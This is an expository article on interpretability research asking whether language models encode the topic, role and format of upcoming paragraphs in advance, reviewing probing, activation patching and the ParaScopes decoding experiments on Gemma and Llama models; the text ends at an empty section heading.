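# What language models encode in advance about paragraph topics, section structure and output format

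## What it means for a model to have planned a paragraph or a format

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. Pretraining scores the network only on predicting the next token. Yet current models' answers keep to a subject over many paragraphs, and they often move from an introduction to a numbered list to a closing remark in an order that looks prepared. Researchers in interpretability, the study of these networks' internal computations, have therefore asked whether a model's internal numbers already hold information about text it has not yet written, such as the topic of the coming paragraph, the outline of the answer, or whether the next block will be prose, code or a list. Most of them call this planning, but the word covers several different claims, and evidence for one often does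 not support the others.

### How a transformer writes

Nearly all of these models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention sublayer, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small network that works on one token's vector at a time. Both add their output to a running vector called the residual stream. An activation here is the vector the model computes for one token at one layer.

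Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, write the residual stream at position *i* and layer *k* as

$$r_i^k = h^k(r_1^{k-1}, \dots, r_i^{k-1})$$

where $h^k$ is the layer. The list on the right stops at *i*. A token's activations depend on that token and on the ones before it, never on later ones, so whatever they hold about later text is a forecast.

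The model uses the top-layer vector of the latest token to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Greedy decoding picks the most probable token. Sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours likely tokens. The chosen token is added to the text, and the process repeats. Later tokens can access the activations of earlier ones through attention, but the model has no separate memory, so it computes the same activations whenever it is given the same text. Any plan the model has is therefore computed from the text so far.

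Under greedy decoding, the prompt determines the entire answer, so in a trivial sense everything is settled before the first word. More useful questions are how much the model has computed about the later text by a given token, and how much that text could still vary under sampling.

### Why next-token training might produce information about later text

*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) gives two explanations for why a model trained to predict the next token might carry information relevant to later ones. Under *pre-caching*, the model computes features that don't help predict the next token because they will help predict later ones. Under *breadcrumbs*, the features that help most with the next token also happen to help with later ones, so the model doesn't sacrifice next-token prediction to compute them.

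Pre-caching is possible because training minimises the sum of the losses at all positions. What the model computes at position *i* affects the loss at a later position *j* through attention, so the gradient (the signal that adjusts the weights) includes terms that favour computation at *i* that lowers the loss at *j*. Wu and colleagues removed those terms, which they call myopic training, and measured how much worse the model became. On an artificial task that required a sine function of each of the last ten inputs, ordinary transformers computed the sines in advance, while myopic ones did little or no better than a model that always outputs zero. On ordinary language, a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 reached a loss of 3.28 with normal training and 3.40 with myopic training, against 5.33 for a version that could not attend to earlier tokens, so most of the benefit of earlier tokens did not depend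 on training the model to prepare for later ones. The gap between normal and myopic training widened with size in the Pythia family of open models, which they tested up to 2.8 billion parameters.

Rofin and colleagues add another route, *circuit sharing*. A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so a feature learned because it is useful at some positions also appears at others where it is not. In tiny models that they trained on children's stories, myopic training raised the loss from 2.53 to 3.29, a much larger increase than in GPT-2. It barely affected the features for parts of speech and grammatical roles. Pre-caching mattered mainly for a token's position in the story, the only feature they tested that concerns the document rather than the sentence.

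That hints at preparation at larger scales, but their test on a full-size model suggests the opposite. They trained linear maps to predict tokens up to five places ahead in Gemma 2 2B, an open model from Google. The maps relied less on the features with the most influence on later predictions than on features that serve the immediate next token. They read this as strong evidence for breadcrumbs. Five tokens is much shorter than a paragraph, though. The two explanations are also hard to separate for a feature like a paragraph's topic, which helps predict both the current word and most of the words after it.

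### The Decodability Hypothesis

*ParaScopes* (Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues, 2025) defines planning by what can be decoded from a model's activations, without specifying the mechanism. Under its Decodability Hypothesis, a model has planned at a given scale, such as the next paragraph, if a decoder can recover content at that scale from the activations before the model writes it. The paper uses the term "residual stream decoder" for any method that reconstructs upcoming text from the residual stream better than chance. It applies its decoders mainly at boundary tokens, which separate two units of text and are usually the double newlines between paragraphs in this work.

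The definition is testable, but its proponents attach two caveats. A sufficiently powerful decoder may infer a plan that the model never formed, because the activations correlate with the text that follows. A decoder's failure also does not rule out a plan, since the information may be encoded in a form that the method could not read.

Most decoders in this literature are probes, which are small classifiers or regressions trained to predict some property of the text from activations. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) describe the general method in *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*. They record the activations at the last prompt token (the prompt representation), let the model write its answer, compute a property *g* of that answer, such as its length, and train a probe to predict *g* from those activations alone. If the probe does non-trivially well, they conclude that the model exhibits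 "response planning".

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, argue that a model hasn't necessarily planned a token just because a probe can predict it in advance. If a model outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a probe could predict its tokens far ahead, but nobody would say that the model plans. They require a representation that causes the later word to appear (forward planning) and also shapes the words leading up to it (backward planning). For instance, a model that is about to write "accountant" has to choose "an" over "a" first. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, define successful planning in nearly the same way. Nainani and Watts (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, also require causal criteria. They found that the instruction-tuned and base versions of Gemma 2 2B switched between planning and improvising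 on similar coding tasks, sometimes from one token to the next.

### Decodable, fixed, causal

This is partly a dispute about the word "planned", and it is easier to ask what someone means by saying that "the model has planned X" at a given token.

When researchers say that a model has planned X, such as a paragraph's topic or format, by a given token, they may mean that X is *decodable*, so some method can predict it from the activations at that token. They may mean that X is *fixed*, so nearly all continuations sampled from that point share it. Or they may mean that the information about X is *causal*, so changing that information changes X. Forward planning in Hanna and Ameisen's sense is a causal claim about X. Backward planning requires more. For a format, it would require the model to shape an opening sentence to lead into a list, for example.

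Researchers test causal claims by intervening on the model's activations. In activation patching, they replace the activations at some token in one run with activations saved from another run, then let the model continue. A related method, steering, adds a vector to the activations instead of replacing them.

None of the three claims guarantees the others. A probe may correctly assign a 60 per cent chance to a list, so the format is partly decodable but not fixed. A format may be fixed because the user demanded it, with the relevant information spread over the words of the request and very little at the token under study. Decodable information can also go unused. Hanna and Ameisen repeated Dong and colleagues' probe for the animal that a story will introduce, then patched in the last prompt token from a different prompt. The story switched to the other prompt's animal in fewer than a tenth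 of cases.

To see what each kind of test would involve, suppose someone asks a chat model how to repot a houseplant. The model starts its answer with the sentence "Most houseplants need a larger pot every year or two." It then produces a double newline and a numbered list of six steps. Let X be "the next block is a numbered list", and consider the point when the model has produced the full stop but not the double newline.

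In *resampling*, the question and the opening sentence stay the same, and the model continues from the full stop a hundred times. If 96 of the continuations go on to a list, the format is fixed at that point. If only 60 do, a list is still the most likely outcome, but the format is not yet fixed. Resampling from the end of the question, before the opening sentence, would show whether writing that sentence changed the odds of a list. The method needs no access to the model's internals, so it cannot show where in the model the information is encoded.

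A *probe* needs many answers, not just this one. The researcher collects a few thousand questions, saves the activations at the end of each answer's opening sentence, labels each case by what follows, trains a classifier on some of the questions and tests it on the rest. Suppose this classifier is right 90 per cent of the time, and a second one, which sees only the words of the question and the opening sentence, is right 88 per cent of the time. The probe's accuracy is then weak evidence that the model planned the format, because the text alone predicts the format almost as well. For example, questions that begin "how do I" tend to get lists.

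*Patching* requires a second run. Suppose the question "Why do houseplants need repotting?" produces the same opening sentence as the how-to question, then a double newline and a paragraph of prose. The researcher copies the activations at the full stop, at every layer, from this run into the how-to run. If the model then writes prose instead of a list, something at that token helped to choose the format. If it still writes a list, the result is harder to interpret, because later tokens can attend to the unpatched question, and the model can work out the format again from there. The donor run's next token should also be a double newline. Patching every layer forces the recipient to emit the donor's next token, so a donor that continued its first paragraph could remove the list for that reason alone.

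Researchers also need to choose carefully which token to study. Pochinkov and colleagues note that the tokenizer of Meta's Llama 3 models merges a full stop and a following double newline into one token, so they switched to Gemma 2 9B for experiments that needed the two as separate tokens.

### Two rival readings of a successful decoder

When a decoder does recover something about a coming paragraph, two less interesting explanations compete with the idea that the model has prepared it.

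One is the *prompt-summary reading*, in which the decoder has picked up a summary of the text so far, from which the continuation is easy to guess. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) describes how this can happen in rhyming verse. If a newline token attends strongly to the word that the next line must rhyme with, its activations will contain the rhyme whether or not any later step uses it. The usual safeguard is the text-only classifier from the houseplant example. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) makes this a formal rule, under which a probe counts as evidence of internal information only if it beats both a constant guess of the most common answer and a classifier that works from the question's text. The comparison can change a conclusion, as in *Why2Speak* (2026), which probes for a model's decision whether to intervene. Its activation probes beat a word-frequency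 classifier only modestly before the model had written out its reasoning, and by a wide margin afterwards.

A probe that beats a word-count baseline shows that the model has extracted information that word counts miss, but not that it has settled on what to write. Activations are a function of the text, so a strong enough text classifier, such as a copy of the model itself, could in principle match any probe.

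The other explanation, the *next-token reading*, is that the decoder recovers only the next token or two and the rest follows from those. For example, the word "Mayan" at the start of a paragraph reveals much of its topic, so a decoder that recovers only that word and continues plausibly will appear to have recovered the whole paragraph. Pochinkov and colleagues control for this with the cheat-*k* baseline, which is text that the model generates from an empty prompt plus the first *k* tokens of the true paragraph. Their decoders perform about as well as this baseline at *k* = 5. Dong and colleagues instead probe only for properties that the first token of the answer cannot determine.

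Evidence from poetry suggests that the worry is justified. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) reports that, in the open models it examines, an intervention at the newline almost completely determined the next token, but its effect disappeared before the end of the line. How far ahead the information reaches may also depend on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports that computation before the output contained information mainly about the next few tokens when models generated strings from a formal grammar, but substantial information about later tokens when they had to find paths.

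Next-token prediction can more easily explain apparent planning of formats than of topics, because the first token usually gives the format away. A numbered list usually starts with the digit 1, and a heading or code block with its opening mark. A probe that distinguishes lists from prose at the double newline may therefore do little more than predict the next character. A convincing test has to start at least one token earlier, or probe for something the opening mark doesn't determine, such as how many items the list will have.

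## Moving one double-newline token into an empty prompt

Pochinkov, Benoit and colleagues (2024) ran the earliest test of advance information about a whole paragraph in *Extracting Paragraphs from LLM Token Activations*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. They asked how much of a paragraph's content a model already holds at the double newline before it. They copied that one token's activations into an almost empty prompt, let the same model write on, and compared the result with the paragraph it had originally written. The new text was often on the same subject, but it is less clear how much of that came from anything beyond the paragraph's first word or two.

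### Two forerunners

The idea of reading an activation by moving it into another prompt was about a year old. In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) took a single vector from one layer of GPT-J-6B, an open model with 28 layers, and used it to replace the last token's vector at the same layer in an unrelated prompt. Their example is the text "Madison Square Garden is located in", which the model continues with "New York City". If the vector for "in" makes the prompt "Please, tell me something about" continue with "New York City" too, then the vector held information about more than the next token.

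Ready-made prompts of this kind gave the token after next correctly at most about a fifth of the time at layer 14, whatever the type of token. Pal and colleagues therefore trained a prompt of ten artificial token vectors to recover more of the information. With it, accuracy on the token after next rose above 48 per cent, compared with 20.1 per cent for a baseline that uses counts of token pairs. Accuracy on that token was highest when the vector came from the middle layers, while accuracy on the next token was highest at the last layer. Pal and colleagues tested only four tokens ahead, and only at places where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly.

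When they tested for the second token, they first appended the original run's next token to the new prompt, so the score measured the combined effect of the vector and that token.

Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, turned this into a general framework. A researcher takes the vector $h_i^\ell$ for token $i$ at layer $\ell$ of a source prompt, passes it through a function $f$, and writes it over the vector at a chosen position and layer of a target prompt:

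$$\bar{h}_{i^*}^{\ell^*} \leftarrow f(h_i^\ell)$$

The function may leave the vector unchanged, and the target prompt may run on the same model or a different one. Future Lens is the special case that uses the same model and the same layer. In *Can Large Language Models Explain Their Internal Mechanisms?*, Hussein, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2024) illustrate the method with the phrase "Diana, Princess of Wales". Their target prompt lists several names, each with a short description, and ends in a placeholder. They replace the placeholder's vector with the one for "Wales" and read the description the model then produces. In a 40-layer model, the description usually began to fit the right person, place or film when the vector came from somewhere in the first 20 layers.

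Ghandeharioun and colleagues caution that in any such reading, the layers after the patch can add information that the vector never held, although nothing further from the source prompt can get in. This is a serious concern when the output is a whole paragraph, because the model's weights could supply most of the text even if the vector held only one telling word.

### Attention around a change of topic

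Before patching anything, Pochinkov and colleagues checked whether paragraph boundaries are visible inside the model. They asked Gemma 2 9B, which has 42 layers, to write about one topic and then a second, each in the same set number of words, without headings or comments. They sampled 50 texts for each of 20 topic pairs at a temperature of 0.3, 1,000 in total, and left out a few in which the model had not kept the two topics apart.

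Pochinkov and colleagues first looked at attention weights, which determine how much each token draws on each earlier one. They summed these over the attention heads in each layer, then averaged over layers and texts. Around the change of topic, tokens attended almost exclusively to their own paragraph. The researchers then compared the outputs of the attention sublayers for different pairs of tokens. Over the first 18 layers, the outputs grew more alike within a paragraph and less alike between the two paragraphs. From about layer 30, this difference shrank. They conjecture that the last layers deal with the overall form of the text, which is much the same for both topics.

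This evidence concerns paragraphs the model has already begun, so it doesn't bear directly on looking ahead. The averaging may also hide layers that behave differently. *Modelling Trajectories: Interim Results* reports a related analysis of about two texts, in which some layers attended clearly across paragraphs while others stayed local. The second topic appears only in the request, so either the newline or the tokens after it must get the topic from there, by some route that reaches back past the first paragraph.

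### The patching procedure

The main experiment asks whether the newline has already obtained it. It runs as follows.

1. The researchers ask Gemma 2 9B for a paragraph on each of two topics. The model writes both, and the second paragraph becomes the reference text.
2. From this run they save the activations of the double newline between the paragraphs, at every layer, for both the attention and the MLP sublayers.
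3. They start a fresh run of the same model on a prompt that contains only the marker that opens every text and a double newline.
4. In the fresh run they replace the activations of the double newline, at every layer, with the saved ones.
5. The model writes on from there, and they compare its text with the reference.

Because the patch covers every layer, the newline in the fresh run is in effect the original newline without its original context. Each new token can attend to that newline, the opening marker and the new tokens before it, but not to the request or the first paragraph. If the new text resembles the reference more than any text by this model would, the extra similarity must have come through the patched token. Pochinkov and colleagues named this procedure the Continuation ParaScope in their later *ParaScopes* paper.

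The procedure uses activation patching, but a success shows only that the topic can be decoded from the newline token. It does not test whether the model relied on that token for the topic in the original run, where it could also attend to the request.

### The results and the next-token leak

To compare texts, Pochinkov and colleagues used a sentence-embedding model, all-mpnet-base-v2, which turns a passage into one vector so that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. The cosine distance between two such vectors $a$ and $b$ is

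$$1 - \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

It is 0 when the vectors point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles, which here means the passages are unrelated.

The patched texts resembled the originals much more closely than did the control texts, which were generated from an empty prompt with no patch. On a two-dimensional map of the embeddings, the patched texts for each pair of topics lay close to the originals, while the control texts were scattered. But this control is too weak, for a reason that Pochinkov and colleagues point out.

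Patching every layer includes the final one, so the fresh run starts with the original run's probabilities for the paragraph's first token and will usually produce the same token or a close alternative. The patched run could therefore do much better than the empty prompt even if the newline encoded only a prediction of the next token.

To fix this, the researchers gave the empty prompt some help too. They added the first one or two tokens of the true paragraph after the double newline and let the model continue without patching. They called these "cheat" tokens, and later work's cheat-*k* baselines come from them.

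| What the model starts from | Mean cosine distance to the original paragraph | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Empty prompt | 0.973 | 0.06 |
| Empty prompt and one true token | 0.616 | 0.293 |
| Empty prompt and two true tokens | 0.303 | 0.239 |
| Empty prompt with the patched newline | 0.214 | 0.210 |

The comparison with one true token addresses the simplest form of the leak, in which the newline carries information only about the next token. The baseline has the exact first token of the reference, while the patched run has only the probabilities from which the model drew that token. The patched texts were still much closer to the originals, at a distance of 0.214 against 0.616 for the baseline, so the newline carried information about the paragraph beyond the next token.

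The comparison with two true tokens is much closer, with a difference of 0.089, or about 0.4 standard deviations. Pochinkov and colleagues report a t-statistic of −8.79 and $p = 3.19 \times 10^{-18}$, and the means and standard deviations in the table give nearly the same t for an ordinary unpaired test with 1,000 texts in each group. Such a test treats the texts as independent, but they come from only 20 pairs of topics, with 50 texts each, so the p-value makes the evidence that the advantage would hold for new topics look stronger than it is.

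### What a lead over two tokens means

Compared with the empty prompt, the patch reduced the distance by 0.759. Two true tokens alone reduced it by 0.670, or 88 per cent as much. Pochinkov and colleagues also conclude that the first two tokens seem to contain most, but not all, of the information.

The two-token baseline does well because a paragraph written on request tends to open by naming its subject. That name is often longer than two tokens, and *Future Lens* had already found that one vector can hold information about several upcoming tokens. A newline that held only the three or four tokens of the topic's name would probably beat the baseline by some margin. The patch's small lead is therefore compatible with the model having encoded either the paragraph's subject or only its opening phrase.

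Sources conflict on whether the opening words named the topics. *ParaScopes: Do Language Models Plan the Upcoming Paragraph?*, a later blog post by the lead author, says this study's prompts told the model not to mention either topic explicitly, partly because the first token would otherwise reveal the topic. The prompt wording in the 2024 paper does not include this instruction, and the paper's sample outputs begin with the topic's name. The scores fit the paper's version better, because two opening tokens would be unlikely to bring a text to within 0.303 of the original if the model had been avoiding the names.

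A further condition would have separated the two possibilities better, because the patched newline and the two-token baseline each provide partial information that overlaps. The researchers could have added the same two true tokens after the patched newline and compared those texts with the two-token baseline, much as Pal and colleagues appended the true next token before testing for the one after it. Both sets of texts would then have started with the same two tokens, and any remaining advantage would have come from the information the newline added.

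The study also lacks a regeneration baseline, in which the model writes the second paragraph again from the full context. Two samples from the full context will still differ somewhat, so it is unclear how much of the remaining distance of 0.214 reflects information missing from the newline token. The later *ParaScopes* experiments include this baseline, along with cheat-*k* baselines of one, five and ten tokens.

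The distance measure also needs some caution, because text-embedding models give too much weight to the start of a passage. *Positional Bias in Multimodal Embedding Models* (2025) cites evidence of this across a range of models, and in *ParaScopes* Pochinkov and colleagues list it as a possible confounder in their comparisons. Two paragraphs with the same opening may therefore seem more alike than they are. This would lower the distance for every condition that begins with the right words, so it casts more doubt on the large drop from 0.973 than on the patch's lead over two tokens. The measure also captures little detail below the level of the subject. Two paragraphs on monster trucks may score as close even if one covers their engines and the other their history.

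The same number of true tokens can also reveal more about some texts than others. The blog post gives the example of a section that starts with the bold heading "Simple Recipe for an Organic One-Pot Pumpkin Soup". The first token is the pair of asterisks that opens the bold type, which reveals the format but not the topic. The first five tokens reach only "Simple Recipe for an". On such text a decoder could match the five-token baseline without knowing the dish, whereas in the 2024 experiment two tokens often revealed the subject. This makes it hard to compare the 2024 result with later scores for the same method, which are slightly below the five-token baseline on a smaller model and more varied text.

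### Harder topics

Pochinkov and colleagues knew that the newline might hold only the next token or two, so they tried the procedure on topics with longer or less obvious names. They looked informally at dozens of these examples, without running the full experiment, and concluded that the newline captures only part of the topic.

For the topic "Alternative energy storage", the original paragraph opened with those three words. All three patched texts printed in the paper began "Alternative energy sources are becoming increasingly", followed by "important" or "popular", and went on to discuss solar panels and wind turbines. They match the original's first two words but lack the third, "storage", which distinguishes this topic from energy in general. An unpatched model given only "Alternative energy" to continue might well have written the same thing.

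The patch worked less well for the topic "Astrophysics recent findings". The original began "Astrophysics has recently made strides", but two of the patched texts opened with recent advancements in artificial intelligence and the third with recent research on AI in healthcare. The patch transferred the idea of recent progress but not the field of science. The opening word seems odd, since the patch should have reproduced the original probabilities for the first token. Perhaps "Recent" was a likely opening that the original run happened not to draw. If so, the newline determined the first token of the patched runs but gave too little information about what should follow, and the model defaulted to a subject it often produces without other guidance.

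One example points the other way. For "Renewable energy sources", all three patched texts started with a disclaimer, which Pochinkov and colleagues call very unusual. Two of them then named renewable energy sources, after more than twenty words of boilerplate unrelated to energy. The next-token reading cannot easily explain this, because the opening words gave no hint of the subject. The third text turned to AI in healthcare again. With so few cases, and no sample of what the model writes from the empty prompt alone, it is hard to rule out that renewable energy is also a subject the model often writes about by default. Still, a proper test should look for outputs like those two, where the topic appears after an opening that doesn't mention it.

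### One model, sudden changes and named topics

All of these results come from Gemma 2 9B. Pochinkov and colleagues expect them to carry over to other transformers, and their later work got above-chance results from the same procedure on Llama 3.2 3B. But the information at a newline can depend heavily on the model. On a rhyming task, *Where's the Plan?* reports that patching the newline had an effect in Gemma 3 27B, but none in the smaller Gemma 3 models or in any Llama 3 model up to 70 billion parameters.

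The abrupt changes of topic were deliberate. In an ordinary essay, a newline that carried over the subject of the last paragraph would also predict the subject of the next. When the first paragraph is about cleaning a house and the second is about kidney disease, patched text about kidneys cannot come from a trace of the first. However, few real documents change subject this abruptly. A model might prepare more at a break where the subject changes completely than at one where it continues, and the study has no data on the second kind. Pochinkov and colleagues suggest trying the method on cohesive text, but note that it would then be difficult to distinguish the model's memory of earlier text from its preparation for the next paragraph.

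A more basic limit is that the request names both topics, so anyone who read it could predict the subject of the second paragraph with near certainty before the model had written a word. The experiment tests only whether information about that topic had reached the newline token. It therefore doesn't rule out the prompt-summary reading.

A harder test would leave the second topic open, for example by asking for a paragraph about house cleaning and then one about anything else. Sampling repeatedly from the newline would show whether the model nearly always writes about the same subject next, and patching the newline's activations into an empty prompt would show whether they lead to that subject there too. If the samples cover many subjects, no decoder could tell from the newline which one a given run will write about, because the activations there are identical in every run.

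## Reconstructing paragraphs and outlines with trained decoders

Patching relies on the model to turn its own activations back into text, so it can miss information that the model doesn't use once the rest of the context is gone. The alternative is to train a separate decoder on many pairs of activations and the paragraphs that followed them. In *ParaScopes*, Pochinkov and colleagues tried both methods on ordinary answers by Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open chat model from Meta. The trained decoder recovered a paragraph's subject better than patching did, but recovered its details less well. The paper doesn't compare either method with a predictor given only the preceding text, so the subject scores are hard to interpret.

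### A million answers

The researchers wanted text that the model was likely to write, because a paragraph by someone else might not match anything the model had encoded in advance. They used Gemma 2 27B to turn extracts from FineWeb-Edu, a large collection of educational web pages, into writing requests. Each request gave a type of document, a title, a vague list of topics and an approximate length. Llama then generated responses to up to a million of these requests at a temperature of 0.3. Splitting the responses at double newlines gave about ten million paragraphs.

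A paragraph in this sense is anything between two double newlines, so a title or a two-word heading counts as one.

These answers mostly keep to one subject, unlike the 2024 texts, which have a forced change of subject. A decoder could therefore name the next paragraph's subject by recovering the previous paragraph's, which affects every score below.

### From 24 sublayers to one SONAR vector

The Autoencoder ParaScope predicts the next paragraph as a single vector, which SONAR, a text autoencoder from Meta, then decodes into text. SONAR's encoder turns a short passage into a vector of 1,024 numbers. Unlike most text-embedding models, SONAR also has a decoder, which turns such a vector back into readable text close to the original.

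For the input, Pochinkov and colleagues took the boundary token before each paragraph and saved what the attention and MLP sublayers added to the residual stream in the last 12 of Llama's 28 layers. That makes 24 vectors per boundary. They standardised each number by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, joined the 24 vectors into one long vector $x$, and fitted a matrix $W$ so that

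$$\hat{z} = W x$$

came as close as possible to the SONAR vector $z$ of the true next paragraph.

Each of Llama 3.2 3B's activations has 3,072 numbers, so $x$ has 24 × 3,072 = 73,728 entries. The matrix has one weight for each pair of input and output, or 1,024 × 73,728 ≈ 75.5 million weights. Pochinkov and colleagues trained it on 100,000 samples.

$W$ can be treated as 1,024 separate regressions, one for each target number in a sample, each with 73,728 weights and 100,000 examples. Comparing all 75.5 million weights with 100,000 samples therefore exaggerates the shortage of data, but there are still fewer than 1.4 examples per weight if a sample is one paragraph, as the paper's usage elsewhere implies. A regression with so little data can easily fit accidental patterns in its training text, so only its scores on new text are informative. All the paragraphs of one answer also need to be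 on the same side of the train-test split. Otherwise the map could learn an answer's subject from some of its paragraphs and reproduce it when tested on the others.

Two things suggest that memorisation was limited. Training ran for only about 980 updates (ten passes in batches of 1,024), which leaves little time to fit noise and perhaps too little to learn everything useful. In an earlier version of the experiment, with about a million paragraphs, the map's error was only slightly lower on the training text (0.750) than on held-out text (0.784), though the gap may not be as small here, with a tenth of the data.

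The held-out error of 0.784 means that the map explained roughly a fifth of the variation among paragraphs. The targets in that version were normalised too, so a map that always produced the average vector would have had an error of about 1.

Because the map has so many inputs, it may also infer a plan the model never formed, even though it is linear. It can learn thousands of associations, such as "text about migraines precedes more text about migraines", and then predict the next paragraph well even if the boundary token held only a summary of the past. The Continuation ParaScope has no weights to train, so it can't learn such associations from the dataset.

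### Scores against the baselines

The baselines are text generated from an empty prompt, text generated with one, five or ten true tokens (cheat-*k*), and regeneration. The cheat-*k* baselines exclude paragraphs where the true tokens would reveal more than half the text. The researchers also ran the true paragraph through SONAR's encoder and decoder, which sets a ceiling for the Autoencoder ParaScope.

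They measured cosine similarity with a small embedding model from the Qwen family, where a higher value means a closer match. They also had GPT-4o-mini grade each text against the original with a rubric. The rubric's "related general domain" level covers pairs such as history and archaeology. For details, "minimal" means the texts share basic points without specifics, and "moderate" means they share points with some supporting facts. The rubric also covered structure, but the paper gives no results for it.

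| Source of the text | Cosine similarity | Related subject or closer | At least minimal detail | At least moderate detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty prompt | 0.20 | 4% | – | – |
| Continuation ParaScope | 0.43 | 43% | 52% | 15% |
| Autoencoder ParaScope | 0.55 | 76% | 57% | 3% |
| Five true tokens (cheat-5) | 0.50 | – | 55% | 17% |
| Ten true tokens (cheat-10) | – | 51% | – | – |
| Regeneration | 0.82 | 99% | – | 79% |
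| True paragraph through SONAR | 0.94 | – | – | – |

Dashes mark scores that the paper does not give as numbers in its text.

On a similarity scale where the empty prompt scores 0 and regeneration scores 1, the Continuation ParaScope scores 0.37, five true tokens score 0.48 and the Autoencoder ParaScope scores 0.56. Both decoders clearly recover some information, but they fall well short of what the full context allows. A second embedding model gave the same order, with scores of 0.33, 0.44 and 0.51.

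The rubric scores show a trade-off that is not visible in the similarity score. The Autoencoder ParaScope reached a related subject in 76 per cent of cases, far more often than the Continuation ParaScope. But it produced moderate detail in only 3 per cent, compared with 15 for the Continuation ParaScope and 17 for five true tokens. This is probably due partly to its training objective, since minimising squared error pushes the map towards the average of all the paragraphs that might follow, which removes names and numbers. The average of several good SONAR vectors also may not correspond to any good paragraph. In the earlier version of the analysis, the judge rated only 2 per cent of the Autoencoder ParaScope's texts as mostly coherent, against 53 per cent for the Continuation ParaScope.

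The minimal-detail column deserves less weight because the judge seems to have given some credit for generic content. The Continuation ParaScope reached a related subject in 43 per cent of cases but shared at least minimal detail in 52 per cent, so some of its texts apparently shared details with a paragraph on an unrelated subject. That can happen when, for example, both are closing paragraphs that recommend further research.

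Pochinkov and colleagues argue that agreement between two very different methods makes it less likely that the recovered information is entirely spurious. The two methods tended to succeed on the same paragraphs, with a rank correlation of 0.43 (Kendall's τ, where 1 is perfect agreement). However, some paragraphs are easier to guess than others by any method, and that alone would produce a positive correlation.

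### "Equivalent to five tokens"

The paper describes the decodable information as equivalent to five or more tokens of future context. This means that, on average, a paragraph reconstructed from the boundary token resembles the true paragraph about as much as one that Llama writes when given only the true paragraph's first five tokens.

A decoder could match the baseline by recovering a paragraph's subject and none of its wording, and the Autoencoder ParaScope comes close to doing that. Matching the baseline therefore doesn't show that the boundary token holds the next five tokens. The subject also affects the paragraph's hundredth word as well as its fifth, so recovering it gives some information about both, and five tokens is not the limit of how far ahead the model has information.

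*Where's the Plan?* describes linear probes trained to predict the token *k* places ahead in general text. Their accuracy fell steadily as *k* grew, and at eight places ahead they did no better than a guess from word frequencies, at any layer of the three models tested. So linear probes stop recovering exact wording within about eight tokens, at least at typical positions in a text. This is compatible with a decoder recovering the subject of a whole paragraph, because very different words can express the same subject.

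The number of true tokens needed to match the Autoencoder ParaScope also depends on the measure. On moderate detail, it scores below the five-token baseline. On subject, it scores 76 per cent, above even the ten-token baseline at 51. However, in the earlier version of the analysis, five true tokens led to a related subject in 55 per cent of cases, slightly more often than ten did, even though more of the true text should not make the subject harder to guess. The most likely causes are noise in the judge's grading and the rule about short paragraphs, which removes anything under 20 tokens from the ten-token baseline but not from the five-token one. The decoder's lead over the ten-token baseline on subject is therefore poor evidence of a lookahead of more than ten tokens.

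The cheat baselines also have less context than the decoder. They start from an empty prompt, so only the true tokens indicate what the document is about. The boundary token given to the decoder comes from a run that has processed the whole request and all the paragraphs so far. A decoder that extracted only "this document is about migraines" would beat a baseline given five tokens such as "In conclusion, the concept" by a wide margin, without any information specific to the next paragraph.

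### Paragraphs that keep their role and lose their subject

Pochinkov and colleagues print five randomly chosen reconstructed paragraphs. Five is too few for statistics, but they give an idea of the reconstructions behind the average scores.

In one example, the original paragraph closes an article on migraines. It opens with "Understanding your migraine triggers is the first step" and then encourages readers to manage their symptoms. The Autoencoder ParaScope's version begins "Understanding your migraine disorders is a key to managing", which preserves the subject and much of the first sentence's structure. Three sentences then repeat the same advice to understand, manage and prevent symptoms. The version omits "triggers", the only word that identifies what the original paragraph adds to the article.

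The Continuation ParaScope's version of the same paragraph also opens with "Understanding" and reads well. Like the original, it is an encouraging close to an article of health advice, but it addresses the wrong health problem, poor sleep. It recommends a consistent schedule and ends by urging the reader to take the first step towards better sleep.

The same split is sharper in another example, where the original begins "In conclusion, the concept of meritocracy". The Continuation ParaScope's paragraph begins with the same words up to "of", but continues with "nothingness" and goes on to discuss physics and philosophy. The patched token was enough to reproduce the first six tokens (counting the comma) and to signal that the answer was ending, but not to reproduce the subject.

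This is what the next-token reading predicts. Llama also would not have to store "meritocracy" at the boundary, because in the original run it could attend to the request and to every earlier mention of the subject when it reached the word "of". The empty prompt removes both the request and those mentions.

The Autoencoder ParaScope's version of that paragraph opens with "In the final analysis" and talks about pluralism, accountability, inclusiveness and a vision of the future. None of this is meritocracy, but it is much closer to it than nothingness is. The activations apparently still held some trace of a social and political subject, which the trained map could find but the patched model did not use. The map also recovered the paragraph's concluding role in different words, as one would expect from a map trained on meaning rather than wording. However, a map could learn to produce a concluding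 paragraph just from a high probability that the next words are "In conclusion".

In a third example, the original text describes a poetry conference in Toronto in 2015. The Continuation ParaScope produced a fluent conference report with placeholders in square brackets for the year, date, place, field and speakers. The Autoencoder ParaScope's output also described a poetry conference, but placed it in Cologne in 2019.

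Recovering the next paragraph's role may be stronger evidence of preparation than recovering its subject. An article's subject is the same before and after the paragraph boundary, so a decoder can get it from a summary of the earlier text. A conclusion is by definition different from what came before it, so a decoder that produces one has to draw on information about the next paragraph. That information may still be easy to work out from the text, since the request states an approximate length and the model can attend to everything it has written so far.

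### The outline of a whole answer

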